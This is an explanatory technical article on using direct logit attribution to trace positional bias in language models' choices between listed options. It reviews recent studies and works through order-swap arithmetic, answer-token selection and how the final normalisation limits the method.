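# Using direct logit attribution to find what drives positional bias in language models, across prompt categories and model sizes

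## Positional bias and how a transformer arrives at an answer

People increasingly ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose between options, such as two summaries or two investments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests twelve models on investment choices. One prompt asks the model to reply with a single letter to choose between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. A cautious investor would choose A and a bolder one B, and neither would be wrong. If the two portfolios are swapped, so that the safe one becomes option B, a model that first answered A should now answer B. Sometimes it answers A again, so it has picked the safe portfolio once and the risky one once, although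 the portfolios themselves haven't changed.

Positional bias is a preference for an option based on its place in the list rather than its content. An option's *slot* is its place in the list (first, second and so on). A bias towards the first slot is *primacy*, and a bias towards the last is *recency*. Both terms come from the psychology of memory, where they describe people's tendency to recall the beginning and end of a list best. An *order swap* means asking the same question again with the two options exchanged.

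### Which models have the bias, and which way it leans

Recent models still show positional bias. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published paper and a copy with one planted flaw, and the models had to pick the sounder design in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of all trials, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs, nearly half, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. When a model got only one order right, it was usually the order with the sound design first, which suggests a primacy bias.

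The size of these figures depends partly on the test, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. In a follow-up check that is perhaps more informative, they used a second model to examine the reasoning for pairs solved in only one order. It found that Opus 4.6 had correctly explained the planted flaw in 92% of its successes on these pairs. So the model was not blindly choosing whichever design came first, but its verdict still depended on the order.

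Other tests found the opposite bias, toward the second slot. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) used three models to judge paired news summaries. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and the first slot in both orders on only one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot, but on fewer pairs (273 against 27), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference (68 against 38).

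These two results don't show that the direction of the bias depends on the model, because the tasks differ as well. Better evidence comes from the portfolio experiment, where every model was given the same menus. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much a portfolio's position alone affects a model's preference. In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, position multiplied the odds of choosing the first-listed portfolio by about four on average. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, it favoured the second-listed portfolio instead, by a factor of about 1.8. The labels always ran A then B, so a preference for the letter A could in principle be mistaken for primacy, but Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels and saw no meaningful difference.

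Even so, the direction of a model's bias can change. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, it reversed when Buchanan and Foster replaced the portfolios they had first selected with randomly drawn ones. The Gemma 4 family favoured the second slot in the portfolio menus, but *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that it consistently favoured the first option, with an effect about five times as large in one test condition as in another. Changing the wording of the question can also reverse the direction. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its view openly, and the last-listed by 23.3 points when the question called for yes or no. Many models show little net preference on a given task. In *PerSo* (2026), which asked for a choice between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45%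 and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

There is also evidence that positional bias is fading, at least for questions with a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each question in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for models, in each of the four slots and measured the gap in accuracy between the best slot and the worst. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the gap was 20.7 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 5.4 for one with 8 billion and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Most of the drop was between the two Qwen3 models, and a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had a gap of 6.6. Li and colleagues also found almost no positional bias in models that reason at length before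 they answer.

The difference from Tampered ML, whose models also reasoned at length, probably comes from how close the choice was. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same slot in both orders, across seven open models. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons when one portfolio was plainly better, in 14% when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. (In their main text they call the bias economically harmless because it acts only on identical portfolios, but the 14% figure contradicts this.) An exam question usually resembles the case where one portfolio is plainly better, at least for a model that knows the answer.

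Questions of taste or value resemble the last case. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models, with reasoning switched off, which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the qualities changed the winner in 46.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's clear answers and 18.8% of GPT-5.6-Terra's. Reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias on such questions. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves before answering, the estimated effect of an option's position grew in three and changed direction in the fourth.

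### From the prompt to the answer

To find which part of a model produces the bias, we need to know what the parts are. We can use the portfolio prompt as an example, which ends with the words "I choose Option". The model then produces its answer.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt becomes a row of tokens, and each token's index in that row is its *token position*. Token positions are different from slots, since the first portfolio occupies one slot but a couple of dozen token positions. A large table called the *embedding* then gives each token a vector, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector for "Option" is the same wherever the word occurs.

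The model keeps one vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*. It starts as the embedding vector, and each later part of the model updates it by adding another vector.

The additions come in layers, a few dozen in most of the models named above. Each layer has *attention heads*, usually many, followed by an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). A head at a given token position compares the residual stream there with the residual stream at other positions and gives each of those positions a weight, with the weights summing to one. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. Only the heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately, applying a non-linear function to the vector there and adding the output to the residual stream.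 In what follows, a *component* is an attention head, an MLP layer or the embedding, each of which adds a vector to the residual stream.

In an attention head, a *causal mask* lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, as MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* explains in an account of work by Xinyi Wu and colleagues. This makes a list of options asymmetric even before training, because the tokens of the second portfolio can draw on the first but not vice versa. Wu and colleagues argue from a mathematical model of attention that the mask by itself favours the beginning of a prompt, and that additional layers amplify the effect. Positional encodings that tie a token more strongly to its neighbours work against this bias towards the beginning, and the training data can add other biases.

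The causal mask is a good reason to expect primacy, but it can't fully explain positional bias. Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 31B both use one, yet they have opposite biases on the same portfolios. The direction of the bias must therefore depend on what each model's components have learned to do.

After the last layer, the vector at the final token position, here that of the word "Option", is a plain sum:

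final residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Two steps turn this vector into an answer. The *final normalisation* rescales it to a standard size. The *unembedding* then compares it with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's *logit*, its raw score. If n is the normalised vector, and u_A and u_B are the stored directions for the tokens "A" and "B", then

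logit of A = n · u_A

logit of B = n · u_B

logit difference = n · (u_A − u_B)

The *logit difference* is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for the other. The softmax function finally converts logits into probabilities, so that the odds of A against B are e raised to the logit difference (at the usual sampling temperature of 1). A difference of zero means even odds, 1 means about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1. Buchanan and Foster's estimated slot effects, +1.38 for Qwen3-14B and −0.57 for Gemma 4 31B, are differences of this kind. The logit difference shows a lean even when the lean is too weak to change the letter the model outputs.

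Only the residual stream at the final token position enters this calculation. The residual streams at other token positions contain the return of each portfolio, but they don't reach the unembedding when the model picks its letter. The figure "12%" can influence the answer only if attention heads carry information about it to the final position, either directly or through positions in between. The same is true of an option's slot. The model has to work out which option came first from the mask, the token positions and the labels, since no component receives this information directly, and the result has to reach the final position before it can affect the answer.

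This also makes positional bias easier to study when the model answers immediately, since the final token position is then the end of a prompt that the researcher wrote. A model that reasons first generates hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer letter, and the slot may have influenced its answer long before the end.

### Where direct logit attribution comes from

Because the final vector is a sum, *direct logit attribution* (DLA) can measure how much each component contributes directly to the logit difference. It does this by passing the component's output at the final token position through the final normalisation and the unembedding.

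The idea took shape over about two years, starting in 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published a post on what became known as the *logit lens*. The method applies GPT-2's unembedding to the whole residual stream after a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. The early predictions were often sensible and tended to get closer to the final prediction with each layer. But because the logit lens is applied to the accumulated total, it can't be used to separate the contributions of individual components.

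The additive view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They described the residual stream as a shared channel to which every component adds its output, and wrote the logits as a sum of separate terms. They mainly studied toy models that had only attention heads and at most two layers.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a real model, GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference between the two names, looked for heads that affected it directly, and compared the output of those heads with the unembedding directions of the names. A few late heads attended to "Mary" and raised its logit. The team then worked backwards from these heads and built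 an account of how the model does the task using 26 of its 144 heads. Much the same analysis applies to a choice between listed options, with "A" and "B" in place of the two names.

If a few heads push towards the first slot when the question is about stocks, the same heads may do so when it is about summaries or job applicants, and larger models of the same family may have similar heads. A study of financial choices in three sizes of Qwen2.5 argues something close to this. If it is right, correcting a few components might remove the bias in many settings at once. There is some reason for doubt, because a change of wording can reverse which position gpt-5-mini favours, and shared components would have to account for that as well. Do the same internal components produce the bias whatever the prompt is about and however large the model is, and can direct logit attribution show it?

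## Measuring the bias and choosing the quantity to split

Direct logit attribution splits whatever logit difference it is applied to. If a model prefers the first-listed stock partly because it is the better stock, the attribution will mix components that respond to position with components that evaluate stocks. So before attributing anything, we need a number that isolates the effect of position and two tokens that represent the two options.

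### Splitting the preference with an order swap

Suppose a model must choose between two stocks, X and Y, and answers with the stock's name, which is a single token. Let F be the logit of the first-listed stock minus the logit of the second-listed one. Suppose F is 3.0 when X is listed first and 1.0 when Y is. F is positive in both orders, so the model picks whichever stock is listed first. But F is larger when X is first, so the model also has some preference for X itself.

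Call the preference that follows the slot the position part, P, and the preference that follows the stock the content part, C, counted as positive when it favours X. When X comes first, both parts favour the first-listed stock. When Y comes first, P still favours the first-listed stock but C now counts against it:

X first: F = P + C = 3.0

Y first: F = P − C = 1.0

The position part is therefore the mean of the two values, and the content part is half their difference:

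P = (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0

C = (3.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 1.0

Buchanan and Foster use the same half difference to remove positional bias from their estimates of risk preference. Here we want to explain the position part, and the same split works for the output of a single component.

The choice flips exactly when the position part is larger in size than the content part, as it is here (2.0 against 1.0). If P is larger than the size of C, then P + C and P − C are both positive, and the model picks the first slot in both orders. If both sums are negative, it picks the second slot in both orders. Otherwise, ties aside, F changes sign with the swap, so the model picks the same stock both times. With a content part of 2.5, the model would have chosen X in both orders, although its position part would still have been 2.0.

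This is why the share of flipped choices is a poor measure of how strong the bias is. In Buchanan and Foster's main set of menus, the average position part was 0.72 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet on menus with about equally attractive portfolios, Gemma picked the same slot in both orders on 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for Llama. Gemma's logits responded about six times as strongly to the portfolios' returns, so its bias had to be larger to override a difference in returns.

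The split is arithmetic that works for any two numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that P is the same for every pair of options, and often it isn't. For example, offering a model the same portfolio twice makes the content part zero. On such menus, Qwen3-14B gave one of the two slots 99.95% of the probability on average, which requires a logit difference of more than 7. On menus with two different portfolios, its average position part was 1.4.

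The position part also depends on which menus are used. On Buchanan and Foster's randomly drawn menus, Qwen3-8B's bias reversed, with its position part going from +0.30 to −0.97. Ten random draws gave values between −1.06 and −0.92, so the reversal was not due to an unlucky sample. A model's position part is an average over a particular set of prompts, and an attribution of it will be too.

### Why logits and not probabilities

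With two possible answers, the probability of the first-listed option is 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). A change in F moves this probability most when the odds are near even. Adding 2 to F raises the probability from 50% to 88% when F is 0, but only from 99.75% to 99.97% when F is 6. A component that adds 2 to F would therefore seem nearly 180 times as important in the first case if its effect were measured in probability, even though its contribution to F is the same in both.

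A component's contribution to the probability also depends on the order in which we count the components. Suppose two components each add 2 to an F that starts at zero. The first one we count raises the probability from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it only from 88% to 98%. In logits, each contributes 2 in either order.

Counting choices loses even more information. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film, in both orders. When the slot decides a pair, each description wins once, which pulls the overall share towards 50%. Across 27 runs, the slot decided a median of 40% of pairs (range 8% to 84%). Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time on the pairs where order made no difference, but only 63% of the time overall,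 so the overall share makes its preference for its own text look much weaker. Direct logit attribution already requires access to the model's internals, so its users have the logits and don't need to rely on counts.

### Why close choices show the bias best

If a flip requires the position part to outweigh the content part, flips should be most common where the content part is small. This explains why Buchanan and Foster's mirrored menus produced no flips when one portfolio was clearly better and many when the two were about equally attractive. The content part averaged 1.8 logits in size on the evenly matched menus, 4.2 when higher return came with higher risk, and 6.1 on the one-sided menus, which is too large for a bias of one or two logits to overturn.

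Exam questions follow the same pattern. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on questions from 12 benchmarks, rotating the options through every slot. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time in a typical case.

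*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) found a weaker relationship in image selection. Seo showed Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes images as well as text, three or four candidate images in three different orders and asked it to pick the one that best matched a description. The order changed the choice on 62.8% of the descriptions whose candidates had the most similar human ratings, and on 53.6% of those whose candidates had the least similar ratings. But human ratings don't measure how close the candidates were for the model. Its picks were only slightly better than random, so it may well have had almost no preference between images that people rated far apart. The content part is a better guide to closeness because it measures the model's own preference.

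The direction of the bias can also vary from prompt to prompt. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image in 27.3% of Seo's trials, almost exactly the 27.8% expected by chance, yet the order still changed its choice on 43% of the descriptions. An average can hide this variation. If the position part were +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its mean would be zero, and averaged attributions could cancel in the same way even if one head caused every flip. For this reason, Ok and colleagues recommend reporting both how often the answer changes and how unevenly the changed answers are spread across the letters.

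All this favours prompts where the model is nearly indifferent between the two options. But using only such prompts would be risky, because Qwen3-14B behaved so differently when the options were identical.

### Choosing the answer tokens

The logit difference compares two single tokens, but an option's name may span several. If the tokenizer splits a company's name into three tokens, the logit at the end of the prompt covers only the first, and it also counts towards every other word that starts with that token. The model scores the later tokens only after writing the first, so an attribution at the final token position of the prompt doesn't cover them.

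Two names can also share their first token. If the options are Bank of America and Bank of Montreal, both answers begin with "Bank". They then have the same unembedding direction, so the logit difference is zero however strongly the model prefers one bank. One remedy is to end the prompt with "Bank of", so that the next token distinguishes them.

A less obvious problem is that a letter with a space in front of it is a different token from the bare letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways to score multiple-choice prompts that end in "Answer:". The researcher can include the space in the prompt and score the bare letter, or end the prompt at the colon and score the space and letter as one token. The choice moved accuracy by up to 11% and changed which of 15 models came top on the MMLU exam. Scoring the space and letter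 together worked better, and it matches how a tokenizer would normally split the finished text. For attribution, the right token is the one the model would produce next, which after "I choose Option" is normally the letter with its space.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, also puts a space before each label in the list of options. With Llama's tokenizer, this makes the label in the list and the label in the answer the same token, which could matter for attribution if a head copies the label it attends to.

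Buchanan and Foster avoided the choice by adding up the probabilities of every token that reads as the right letter, in upper or lower case. For "A", that meant six tokens in Qwen3 and seven in Llama 3.1. This is a sensible way to measure a preference, but it makes attribution harder. The combined score is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, not the product of the final vector with a single stored direction, so the components' contributions no longer add up to it exactly. It's simpler to score one token per option and check that the other variants have little probability.

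Using letters as answers avoids the problem of long or overlapping names, because "A" and "B" are single tokens in every model in the portfolio experiment. However, letters change what the order swap measures. When the model answers with a name, the swap moves that name to the other slot, so a general tendency to output the word "X" is counted in the content part. When the model answers with a letter and the list always runs A then B, F is always the logit of A minus the logit of B. A general tendency to output the letter A is then counted in the position part, where it can't be distinguished from primacy.

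### Separating the slot from the label

Models could easily favor some option letters over others. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that "A" may be a more common token than "D" in English text. Some of the models tested there avoided option D, but D was always last, so they may have been avoiding the last position rather than the letter.

Many experiments can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its slot. When Li and colleagues moved the correct answer from A to B in prompts that included five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped by 56.9 points. Their lists always ran from A to D, so the drop could come from the letter, the slot or both. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question three times with the option texts rearranged, and taking a majority vote, raised its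 accuracy from 84% to 92%. But D stayed last in every arrangement, so this test couldn't separate the effects of letter and slot either.

Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for the different letters from a small sample of questions, then looked at the answers on the remaining questions that changed with the order of the options. On four-option questions, those answers leaned strongly towards the preferred letters, with a typical similarity of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't settle whether the models prefer letters or slots, because the letters again stayed in alphabetical order and, as they note, a preference for a letter is then also a preference for a slot.

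To separate the two, researchers can swap the labels independently of the options. If L is the part of the preference that follows the label, counted as positive when it favours A, there are four prompts for each pair:

X first, labels A then B: F = P + C + L

X first, labels B then A: F = P + C − L

Y first, labels A then B: F = P − C + L

Y first, labels B then A: F = P − C − L

P is the mean of all four values, which removes any preference for a letter. L is half the difference between the average with A first and the average with B first. As a check, the top and bottom lines should have the same sum as the middle two. If they don't, the three parts don't simply add. A model might react to a list that starts with B because it is unusual, but labels with no natural order avoid this problem.

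The bias persists with arbitrary labels, as Buchanan and Foster's check with random labels had suggested. In Seo's experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 48.8% of trials with letters and 51.8% with arbitrary two-character codes, where chance would give 27.8%. Reordering the images changed its choice on 59.7% of descriptions with letters and 62.7% with codes, so the letters do not cause the bias in this model.

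Removing the option labels can strengthen the preference for the first slot. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions with and without letters on the options. Without letters, nine of the ten put the correct answer first more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct the share rose from 19.9% to 42.3%, and across all ten models the odds rose by a factor of 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 1.87). This is weaker evidence about how models choose answers, because these models were writing the options themselves, and it's natural to write the right answer first and then invent the wrong ones. It does suggest that letters can hide a preference for the first slot as well as imitate one.

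### Checks on the prompt set

Before attributing the position part to anything, it's worth checking the prompts themselves:

- Ask every question in both orders, and keep P and C for each pair as well as their averages.
- Include some pairs of identical options, some close choices and some easy ones.
- Run every answer through the tokenizer of every model in the comparison. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B use the same token numbers for their letters, but Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 don't.
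- Add up the probability of the answer tokens. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 gave the letters more than 99.9% in the portfolio experiment, but Llama 3.1 70B gave them only about 76%, so nearly a quarter of the time it would have answered with something else.
- If the answers are letters, swap the labels separately or replace them with arbitrary codes.
- Reword the question. When Buchanan and Foster offered Ministral 3 8B two identical portfolios, it gave its preferred slot 96% of the probability on average with their usual wording, and 64% when they set out the same figures as a compact table.

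## Splitting the preference by layer, head and MLP

Direct logit attribution divides a logit difference among the model's components and needs only one run. Every step between the final residual stream and the logit difference is linear except the division inside the final normalisation, which is the only reason the method's estimate of each component's direct effect is not exact.

### The calculation

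Let r be the residual stream at the final token position after the last layer, and let c be the vector that one component adds to the stream at that position. These vectors, summed over all components including the embedding, equal r.

The final normalisation is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) compares. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of r's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use, divides r by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, without subtracting the mean or adding a bias. In both, only the division is non-linear, because the divisor depends on r, so we can merge the other steps into the unembedding beforehand.

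With RMSNorm, this means multiplying the difference between the two answers' unembedding directions by the gain, entry by entry:

d = gain × (u_first − u_second)

If s(r) is the divisor, or *scale*, the logit difference between the first-listed option and the second is

F = d · r / s(r)

Since r is a sum, so is d · r, and each component's share of F is

share of c = d · c / s(r)

Both formulas use the same s(r), the scale of the whole stream in the actual run, which the method treats as a constant. Passing c through the model's normalisation by itself would be a mistake, because it would divide c by its own size and could make a tiny output look as important as a huge one.

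In practice, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the prompt once, and store every component's output at the final token position along with s(r).
2. Subtract the second answer's unembedding direction from the first's, and multiply by the gain to get d.
3. Take the product of d with each stored output, and divide by s(r).
4. Add up the shares and compare the total with the logit difference that the model produced.

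The first step takes a little extra work for attention heads, because most software joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix, without computing each head's output separately. Each head uses only its own block of that matrix, so multiplying the head's result by that block gives the vector it adds to the stream.

In an invented example, the choice is between stocks X and Y, X is listed first, and F is 3.0. Only head A, head B and one MLP contribute, and their products with d are 4, 3 and −1. Dividing by a scale of 2 gives shares of +2.0, +1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3.0. When Y is listed first, d is recomputed as Y's direction minus X's. The shares are now +2.0, −1.5 and +0.5, which add up to 1.0, the value of F in that order.

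It's best to report contributions in logits rather than percentages. Head A adds 2.0 logits in both orders, but this is 67% of the total in the first order and 200% in the second.

The same formula works at any level of detail. An attention layer's share is the sum of its heads' shares (plus that of the layer's output bias, if it has one), and an MLP's share is the sum of its neurons' shares. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, few enough to list them all. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so a researcher might start with whole layers and then split those with the largest shares into heads or neurons.

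Starting with whole layers is risky because opposite shares can cancel. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, split the word's logit into one share per attention layer and one per MLP. In the last layers, the attention shares were negative, while the MLP shares were positive and grew sharply. A single total for each layer would have hidden this. Two heads in one attention layer can cancel in the same way, so a small total for the layer doesn't rule out a head with a large share.

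### Checking that the shares add up

Algebraically, the shares must add up to the logit difference. If the total is clearly off, the calculation has left something out or the model does something that the formula doesn't include.

The embedding at the final token position is easy to overlook because it has no information about the options, but it can still favour one answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied the unembedding to the embedding alone in five open models answering true-or-false questions. All five already leaned substantially towards one answer. The lean depended on the token at the final position, a marker that opens the model's turn, and not on the question. If the options are always listed as A then B, such a lean would count towards the position part, like any general preference for a letter.

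Decompositions also often omit biases. LayerNorm's own bias adds a fixed amount to the logit difference that belongs to no component. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) keeps this amount as a separate constant and divides the rest among the embedding, the attention layers and the MLPs. GPT-2's attention layers and MLPs also have output biases, which go into the residual stream and need to be counted there.

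Some models, including OLMo-3 and Gemma 2, normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so the attribution has to include this step. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) attributes a model's decision to refuse a request to the model's components. In OLMo-3 7B, the components' contributions at first added up to 3.05 times the signal they were supposed to explain. Including the normalisation brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks the extra step, gave 1.0008 without any correction. Without checking the sum, researchers could have missed the error in OLMo-3, because a list of shares looks equally plausible when all of them are too large.

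The Gemma 4 models raise a different problem because they apply a *softcap*, a function that compresses large logits, after the unembedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, excluded two Gemma 4 models from a comparison of linear methods for this reason. For attribution, the simplest solution is to compute the logit difference before the cap and divide that among the layers, heads and MLPs. The cap doesn't change which answer has the higher logit, but it changes the gap between them, so the shares would not add up exactly to the slot effect of −0.57 that Buchanan and Foster estimated from the output of Gemma 4 31B.

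A small mismatch between the shares and the logit difference may only be rounding error. Chlenski and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in a 16-bit number format, and the two matched to within 0.086. In a run like that, a share of a few hundredths of a logit is weak evidence.

### The logit lens reads a running total

The logit lens reading after a given layer is d · h / s(h), where h is the whole residual stream at that point. After the final layer, this reading equals F.

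Suppose that head A, head B and the MLP are in successive layers, in that order, and that the scale grows from 1 to 1.75 to 2 as they add their outputs. With X listed first, the two methods give:

| | Head A | Head B | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of products with d | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Scale at that point | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Logit lens reading | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Change in the reading | +4.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
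| Direct logit attribution | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

To get a layer's contribution from the lens, we have to subtract the previous reading. The readings themselves are not a decomposition, because each one includes the contributions of earlier components. They add up to 11.0, and the 3.0 after the MLP mostly reflects the two heads before it.

Even these changes differ from the shares, although both rows add up to 3.0. When head B added its output, the running total and the scale both grew by a factor of 1.75, so the reading stayed at 4.0. If the lens used the final scale of 2 throughout, its readings would be 2.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and the changes would match the shares.

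Both rows are valid. The change in the lens depends on what the stream contained when a layer added its output, while the share depends only on the finished stream. *READ* (2026), which attributes the decisions of a video model, uses the first approach, crediting each block with the change in the normalised score across it. But the heads in one layer add their outputs at the same time, so the lens gives a single change for all of them, while direct logit attribution can separate their contributions.

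The two methods work well together. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model wrote a plus where a minus belonged, or the reverse. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the written sign took the lead, in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. In some of Qwen2.5-72B's errors it peaked before the first layer, because the embedding of the preceding token already favoured a minus. That preference disappeared in the middle layers, and the sign was settled only at 95% to 99% of the network's depth.

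Direct logit attribution then separated the effects of individual layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, the MLPs in layers 75 and 78 favoured a minus whether the model was writing a plus or a minus, while layer 77 pushed hardest towards a plus when the model wrote one. The lens reading after layer 78 would show only the combined effect of the layers up to that point.

Researchers use the terms "logit lens" and "direct logit attribution" inconsistently. Heimersheim treats them as two names for one method, while others use "logit lens" for applying the unembedding to a single component's output. The important difference is whether the unembedding is applied to one component's output or to the accumulated residual stream.

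### What the fixed scale leaves out

A component's share is meant to measure its *direct effect*, which is how much the logit difference would change if we deleted the component's output from the final sum and left every other output as it was. (What the component changes through later components is a separate matter, which requires re-running the model.) But deleting c also changes the scale, from s(r) to s(r − c):

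direct effect of c = d · r / s(r) − d · (r − c) / s(r − c)

Subtracting the share, d · c / s(r), leaves the normalisation error:

direct effect − share = d · (r − c) × (1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c))

In the stock example, deleting head A leaves a product of 2, from head B and the MLP. If the scale stayed at 2, the logit difference would fall from 3.0 to 1.0, a drop equal to head A's share of 2.0. If the scale instead falls to 1.6, the new logit difference is 2/1.6 = 1.25, so the direct effect is 1.75, which is 0.25 less than head A's share. The formula gives the same error, 2 × (1/2 − 1/1.6) = −0.25.

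Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a way to split this change into two parts. When the scale falls from 2 to 1.6, each component's contribution to the logits is multiplied by 1.25. This raises the existing logit difference of 3.0 by 0.75, but it also increases the loss from head A from 2.0 to 2.5. The logit difference therefore drops by 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

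The scale usually falls, because components tend to write in similar directions and removing one shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Deleting the head's output lowered the scale on all of these tokens, and replacing the output with its average did so on 98.75%. They chose this head because it showed the effect well, so other heads may show it less.

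Because the error depends on what remains in the stream, even a component with a share of zero can have a direct effect. Suppose a component's product with d is 0, but deleting it would lower the scale from 2 to 1.6. The logit difference would rise from 3.0 to 6/1.6 = 3.75, so the component had been weakening the preference by 0.75. Some neurons in real models work roughly this way. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing any one neuron's activation with its mean made the model's predictions worse, but it made no difference in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

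A component can also have a nonzero share but no direct effect. If its output is exactly a tenth of r, its share of a logit difference of 3.0 is 0.3. But deleting it would only shorten the stream by a tenth, which the normalisation would undo, so its direct effect is zero. *READ* makes this objection to shares that add up perfectly. The problem was sizeable in its video model, where 32% to 44% of the readout direction lay along the stream, and changes along the stream don't affect the score. Passing the sum check therefore doesn't guarantee that each share is a good estimate of a direct effect.

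A component that affects only the scale can strengthen or weaken a model's preference for one slot, but it can't switch that preference to the other slot, because changing the scale multiplies the whole logit difference by a positive number.

The error is also simpler when the choice is close, which is when positional bias shows best. If F is zero, the direct effect is the share multiplied by s(r)/s(r − c), so the share has the right sign and a component with no share has no direct effect. Asking in both orders doesn't remove the error. If the model prefers the first slot both times, and deleting a head lowers the scale both times, the head's direct effect will usually be below its share in both orders, so the error ends up in the position part.

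Heads can also rank differently by direct effect than by share, because the shares all use s(r) but each direct effect has its own s(r − c). If deleting head B raised the scale from 2 to 2.5, head B's direct effect would be 3.0 − 3/2.5 = 1.8, just above head A's 1.75, although head B's share is smaller. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the final normalisation as harmless to rankings because the scale is about the same for every head at a given step, which is true for shares but not necessarily for direct effects.

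A head can write the same vector in two prompts and still have a smaller share in one of them, because the rest of the residual stream is larger there. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* deals with this by splitting the ratio between two average log-odds into a factor for what the components wrote and a factor for the scale. The same split could show whether a difference in a head's share between questions about stocks and questions about job applicants comes from the head's output or from the scale.

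### How large the error is in real models

Baroni and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a large collection of text. They calculated each attention head's share of the correct next token's logit. To find the head's direct effect, they then subtracted its output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the logit. The share differed from the direct effect by an average of 49.07% of the effect's typical size, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%.

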